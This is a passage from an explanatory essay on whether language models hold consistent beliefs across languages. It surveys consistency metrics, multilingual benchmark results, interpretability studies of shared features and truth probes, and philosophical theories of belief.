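The weights add up to 1, and each is about 2.7 times the next, so the three weights here are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the English order is Apple, Google, Nintendo and the Hungarian order is Apple, Nintendo, Google, the score is 0.67 + 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.88. If the Hungarian order is Google, Apple, Nintendo, the score is 0.33.

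The score does not depend on whether the answers are right, so a model that wrongly ranks Nintendo first in both languages still counts as consistent. That suits a test of belief, since a bilingual person with a false belief will usually give the same false answer in both languages. BLOOM-3b averaged only 25%, and a fivefold increase in size within the BLOOM family raised the average by about two points.

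A model that is always right gives the same answer in every language, so accuracy alone can produce agreement. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) therefore separates pairs of answers that are both right, both wrong, or one of each before comparing how consistent two methods are. For questions about belief, the pairs that are both wrong seem the most informative. Two right answers may match only because the texts in each language contain the truth. The same odd mistake in Portuguese and Mandarin suggests a common source, though that source could be an error people have repeated in both languages.

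### Results from recent models

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad (2026) tested four models in October 2025 on 433 engineering questions, in the original Persian and in English. Each question had four options.

| Model | Right in English | Right in Persian | Same option in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.6% | 79.2% | 83.4% |
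| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5% | 78.3% | 82.7% |
| Grok 4 | 73.0% | 70.4% | 74.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.1% | 71.4% | 74.8% |

Accuracy was nearly the same in both languages, but each model got between 14% and 20% of the questions right in one language and wrong in the other. Poor translation probably isn't the reason, since there were only five questions that three or more models got right in the same language and wrong in the other. Chance might explain the differences. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad asked each question once per language, so we can't tell how often a model would have changed its answer if they had asked twice in English.

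Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models the Swiss government's summaries of 48 referendums in German, French, Italian and Romansh and told them to vote yes or no. He set the temperature to zero to reduce the role of chance. GPT-5.4 cast the same vote in all four languages on 98% of the referendums, but Mistral Large did so on only 50%. Tossing a coin for every vote would give 12.5% on average.

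A vote is not quite a belief, because it also depends on what the voter wants. A system could also get a perfect consistency score by voting no on every proposal, regardless of its content. Grok 4.20 nearly did this in German. It voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals, about as often on progressive ones as on conservative ones.

### A founding date in Hindi and Hebrew

*ECLeKTic* (2025) is a set of questions about facts that appear in only one language's Wikipedia. Gemini 2.0 Pro, the best model in the original tests, answered correctly in both the article's language and another language only 41.3% of the time. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, discuss the ECLeKTic question "When was Kreeda Bharti established?", which comes from a Hindi article. Gemini 2.5 Flash gives the right answer, 1992, in Hindi, but is often wrong in Hebrew.

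Suppose a language model is asked for the year of an event and answers 1992 in Hindi but 1975 in Hebrew. It may have two contradictory beliefs, with the language of the question determining which one it expresses. It may have no belief about the date, because a believer's answer wouldn't depend on the language. Or perhaps it believes the date was 1992 and expresses this badly in Hebrew.

One pair of answers fits all three readings, but asking many times can help to tell them apart. The model's Hebrew answers should cluster around a wrong date if it had a different belief in Hebrew, but could fall almost anywhere if it had no information about Kreeda Bharti in that language. Piratla and colleagues collected a hundred answers in each of several languages. The answers in languages other than Hindi were spread over many years but centred on roughly the same date as the Hindi ones.

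Piratla and colleagues then tested whether this was typical. They asked each question ten times in each language and combined the answers, which removes much of the scatter. With less scatter, answers in two languages should become more similar if the model favours the same answer in both, and differ more reliably if it favours different ones. Across five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the answers became more similar. The researchers estimate that scatter, rather than a different favoured answer, explains the differences for 90–95% of questions.

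This makes the two-beliefs reading unlikely for most questions, but it shows less clearly whether the model has no belief or one belief that it expresses badly. A man whose guesses range from 1962 to 2022 doesn't believe that the date was 1992, even if his guesses average 1992. If we say that the model is confident in Hindi and unsure in Hebrew, its degree of belief depends on the language of the question. We also can't simply remove the scatter by lowering the temperature. Gemini's answers to this question averaged 1991.7 at the default temperature, but at zero it gave 1986 every time.

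The model may also fail to connect the Hebrew spelling of the name with the organisation it has information about in Hindi. It would then resemble Kripke's Pierre, and its Hebrew answer might not be about Kreeda Bharti. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that models hardly ever recall facts consistently when they fail to match names across languages.

Some differences between a model's answers in different languages are not disagreements. If a singer has both German and Bulgarian nationality, either is a correct answer to a question about her nationality. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, repeatedly asked four models open questions in six languages. The mix of answers varied much more between languages for people's occupations and cities of origin than for capital cities. Manev also told one model,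 Gemma 3, to answer English questions from the perspective of someone who spoke German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Its answers generally moved towards those it gave in that language, so it could already give those answers in English but was less likely to without the instruction.

### Shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, looked for a common core behind a model's outputs in different languages. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete the sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese, and traced its *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. In all three languages, features for smallness and oppositeness activated features for largeness. Other features tracked the language of the sentence and steered the output towards a word in that language.

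The researchers then replaced the features for oppositeness with features for synonymy, which they had found using an English sentence, and the model produced a synonym of "small" in each language. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it produced an opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the features that tracked the language changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning. To get a synonym, they had to make the synonymy features six times as active as they normally are, so this test is better evidence of what the features can do than of what they usually do.

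The sharing was only partial. Of the 27 features that the researchers counted as multilingual, 20 were active for all three sentences, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in their simplified diagrams of all three. When the researchers compared paragraphs with their French and Chinese translations, the features overlapped most in the middle of the network, while those near the beginning and end mostly belonged to one language. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did.

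In Averroes's terms, all this concerns conception rather than assent. A model could use the same features in every language for bridges and for being closed, yet output in Portuguese that the bridge is closed and in Mandarin that it is open.

Later studies examine something closer to belief. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) identifies a pattern of activity for negation in English, then adds it to or removes it from a model's states in four languages. Adding it turned affirmative into negative in 48–100% of cases, and removing it had the reverse effect in 77–99%, depending on the model and language. Such patterns need not depend on English, since *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that shared circuits formed even in models whose training text had no dominant language.

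*Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) traces much of the disagreement between outputs in different languages to the last layers. Through most of the network, the models it examines process facts in much the same way regardless of language, and errors arise when they convert the result into a particular language.

### When the verdict leaves out what is inside

In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,500 claims, half of them true, in eight languages. They compared each model's true-or-false verdicts with those of a probe, a small program that learns to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. The score is the chance that a true claim ranks above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. In Arabic, the verdicts of the smallest model, Llama-3B, scored 0.523, while the probe scored 0.871 on the same model's activity. The model's verdicts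 therefore barely reflected the information it contained about which claims were true.

Ahmad and colleagues suspected that the information lay in a direction that the final layers didn't use. Each claim can be pictured as a point on a sheet of paper, with the final layers using only its left-right position. In English, true claims are on the right and false ones on the left, so the verdicts are correct. In Arabic, true claims are at the top and false ones at the bottom. The two groups are just as far apart, but their left-right positions don't distinguish them. Turning the paper a quarter turn clockwise would put the true Arabic claims on the right and the false ones on the left.

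For each language, the researchers calculated the turn that best lined up the model's states with its states for the same claims in English. For Arabic, the correction at each chosen layer was

new state = (old state − Arabic average) × rotation + English average.

They applied the correction at up to three layers and left the model's parameters unchanged. On claims they hadn't used to calculate it, Llama-3B's Arabic score rose from 0.523 to 0.841. The correction didn't work if they mixed up which translation went with which English claim. Averaged over all the models and the seven other languages, the score was 0.820 without correction, 0.853 with the correct pairs and 0.621 with the mixed-up pairs.

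Llama-3B in Arabic was an extreme case. On average, English led the other languages by only 0.046, and slightly more than half of this gap came from weaker information inside the model, which no rotation can repair. The correction raised DeepSeek-67B's Arabic score only from 0.642 to 0.658. The experiment used a single form of question with a one-word verdict, so it doesn't show whether the correction would help with longer answers.

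A behaviourist who listed the movements that express a belief needed a rule for extending the list. The rotation is roughly such a rule for inner states. Ahmad and colleagues used translated pairs to find it, but it then worked on new claims without anyone interpreting them. A strict behaviourist can't use it, because it applies to what happens inside the model.

The models in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) are a closer parallel to the three neighbours, because each learned a single language separately. The researchers rotated an inner state from the English model and inserted it into a model of another language. In a test on capital cities, this moved the second model's prediction towards the English model's city in 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for a random state. If separate models can have matching inner structures, perhaps Rosa and the Mandarin speaker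 do too, though no study of models has shown this.

### Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards

A probe that can pick out true claims hasn't necessarily found a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling an inner state belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** what researchers read from the state should mostly be right on subjects where they expect the model to have true beliefs.
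- **Coherence:** the states should be roughly consistent with one another, and the reading should stay the same when someone rephrases a claim without changing its meaning.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the state should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model should use the state, in the way one uses a belief, to determine its output.

Accuracy is the easiest to test, and Ahmad and colleagues' probes do well on it, scoring 0.935 in English and an average of 0.910 in the other languages. But a probe can be accurate without tracking truth. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that on any usable set of claims, truth correlates with other properties, such as being believed by most Westerners. A probe they had tested earlier was over 80% accurate on claims like "Paris is the capital of France", but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they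 added claims containing "not". Ahmad and colleagues' false claims pair a subject with the wrong object, so their probes might partly detect which names often occur together.

Translation is a demanding test of coherence because it replaces nearly every word and keeps the meaning. If the same negation pattern works in four languages, that suggests coherence, since a coherent believer who accepts a claim rejects its negation in any language. The disagreements between Persian and English exam answers suggest incoherence, but they are disagreements between outputs, and a model might have a coherent inner state and still fail to express it.

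Herrmann and Levinstein define uniformity in terms of topics, but we can extend it to languages. Ahmad and colleagues needed a different rotation for each language, and sometimes different layers, so one fixed method of reading truth did not work in every language. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that more complicated methods may count as uniform if researchers know in advance where to look. A table with one rotation per language might therefore count, if each rotation worked for every topic in its language.

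The requirement that a model use its information is the hardest for Llama-3B to meet in Arabic. Its internal state contains information about which claims are true, but before the correction that information hardly affects the verdict. By this standard, the information isn't yet working as a belief when the model answers in Arabic, though a small change could make it one. The Claude experiments do show that the model uses the features the researchers altered, but to find a word rather than to judge a claim. A fuller test would change what the model represents about the bridge and check whether its reports and its recommended routes both changed in every language.

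### What the theories make of the mismatch

Representationalism fits the view that the model has one belief and expresses it badly. The model would be like the man who remembers his old friend's name only when he sees it on a list. But a state that affects nothing doesn't play the role that most representationalists require of a belief. They could reply that the model's belief is stored in its parameters and does play that role when the question is in English. They would then have to explain why the parameters count as storing one belief that the model sometimes fails to express, rather than just an ability to answer in English.

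For a broad dispositionalist like Schwitzgebel, a model that gives the right date in Hindi and scattered dates in Hebrew is an in-between case, and there is no further fact about what it really believes. The rotation may explain the mixed pattern, but it doesn't show that the model had the belief all along.

An interpretationist would ask which description predicts more. If the model has one belief about the date but answers unreliably in Hebrew, combining many answers should help. If it has a different belief in Hebrew, the disagreement should be steady. The results favour the first description for most questions. Smolin and Wilder's method could test this further by estimating a degree of belief from Hindi answers and using it to predict decisions in Hebrew.

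Suppose the outputs agree but don't come from a shared state. The council might give its system two notices about the bridge, one in Portuguese and one in Mandarin, and program it to consult only the notice in the visitor's language. Rosa and the Mandarin speaker would get the same advice. A representationalist could say that the system has two records with the same content. If only present answers count, a dispositionalist or an interpretationist has no reason to deny that this is one belief.

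The difference would show when the facts changed. If the council updated only the Portuguese notice after the bridge reopened, the system would send Rosa across it and keep sending the Mandarin speaker by way of the mill. Someone who counts dispositions to revise as part of belief can therefore detect the separate records from the system's behaviour alone. In a similar small test, Qi and colleagues altered a model to insert a few new facts in English, and the facts carried over only to languages in which the model's answers already agreed closely with its English ones.

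Developers can also train models to be more consistent across languages, which makes agreement harder to interpret. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared several such training methods using 60,000 facts in 12 languages. Training on correct answers improved accuracy the most on questions like those in training, but it did not improve consistency the most. Another method, which rewarded agreement between languages, was associated with less language-specific processing inside the model. Two models could therefore give equally consistent answers while one relied on a shared state and the other on separate ones. To tell them apart, a tester could teach each model a new fact in one language and ask about it in another.
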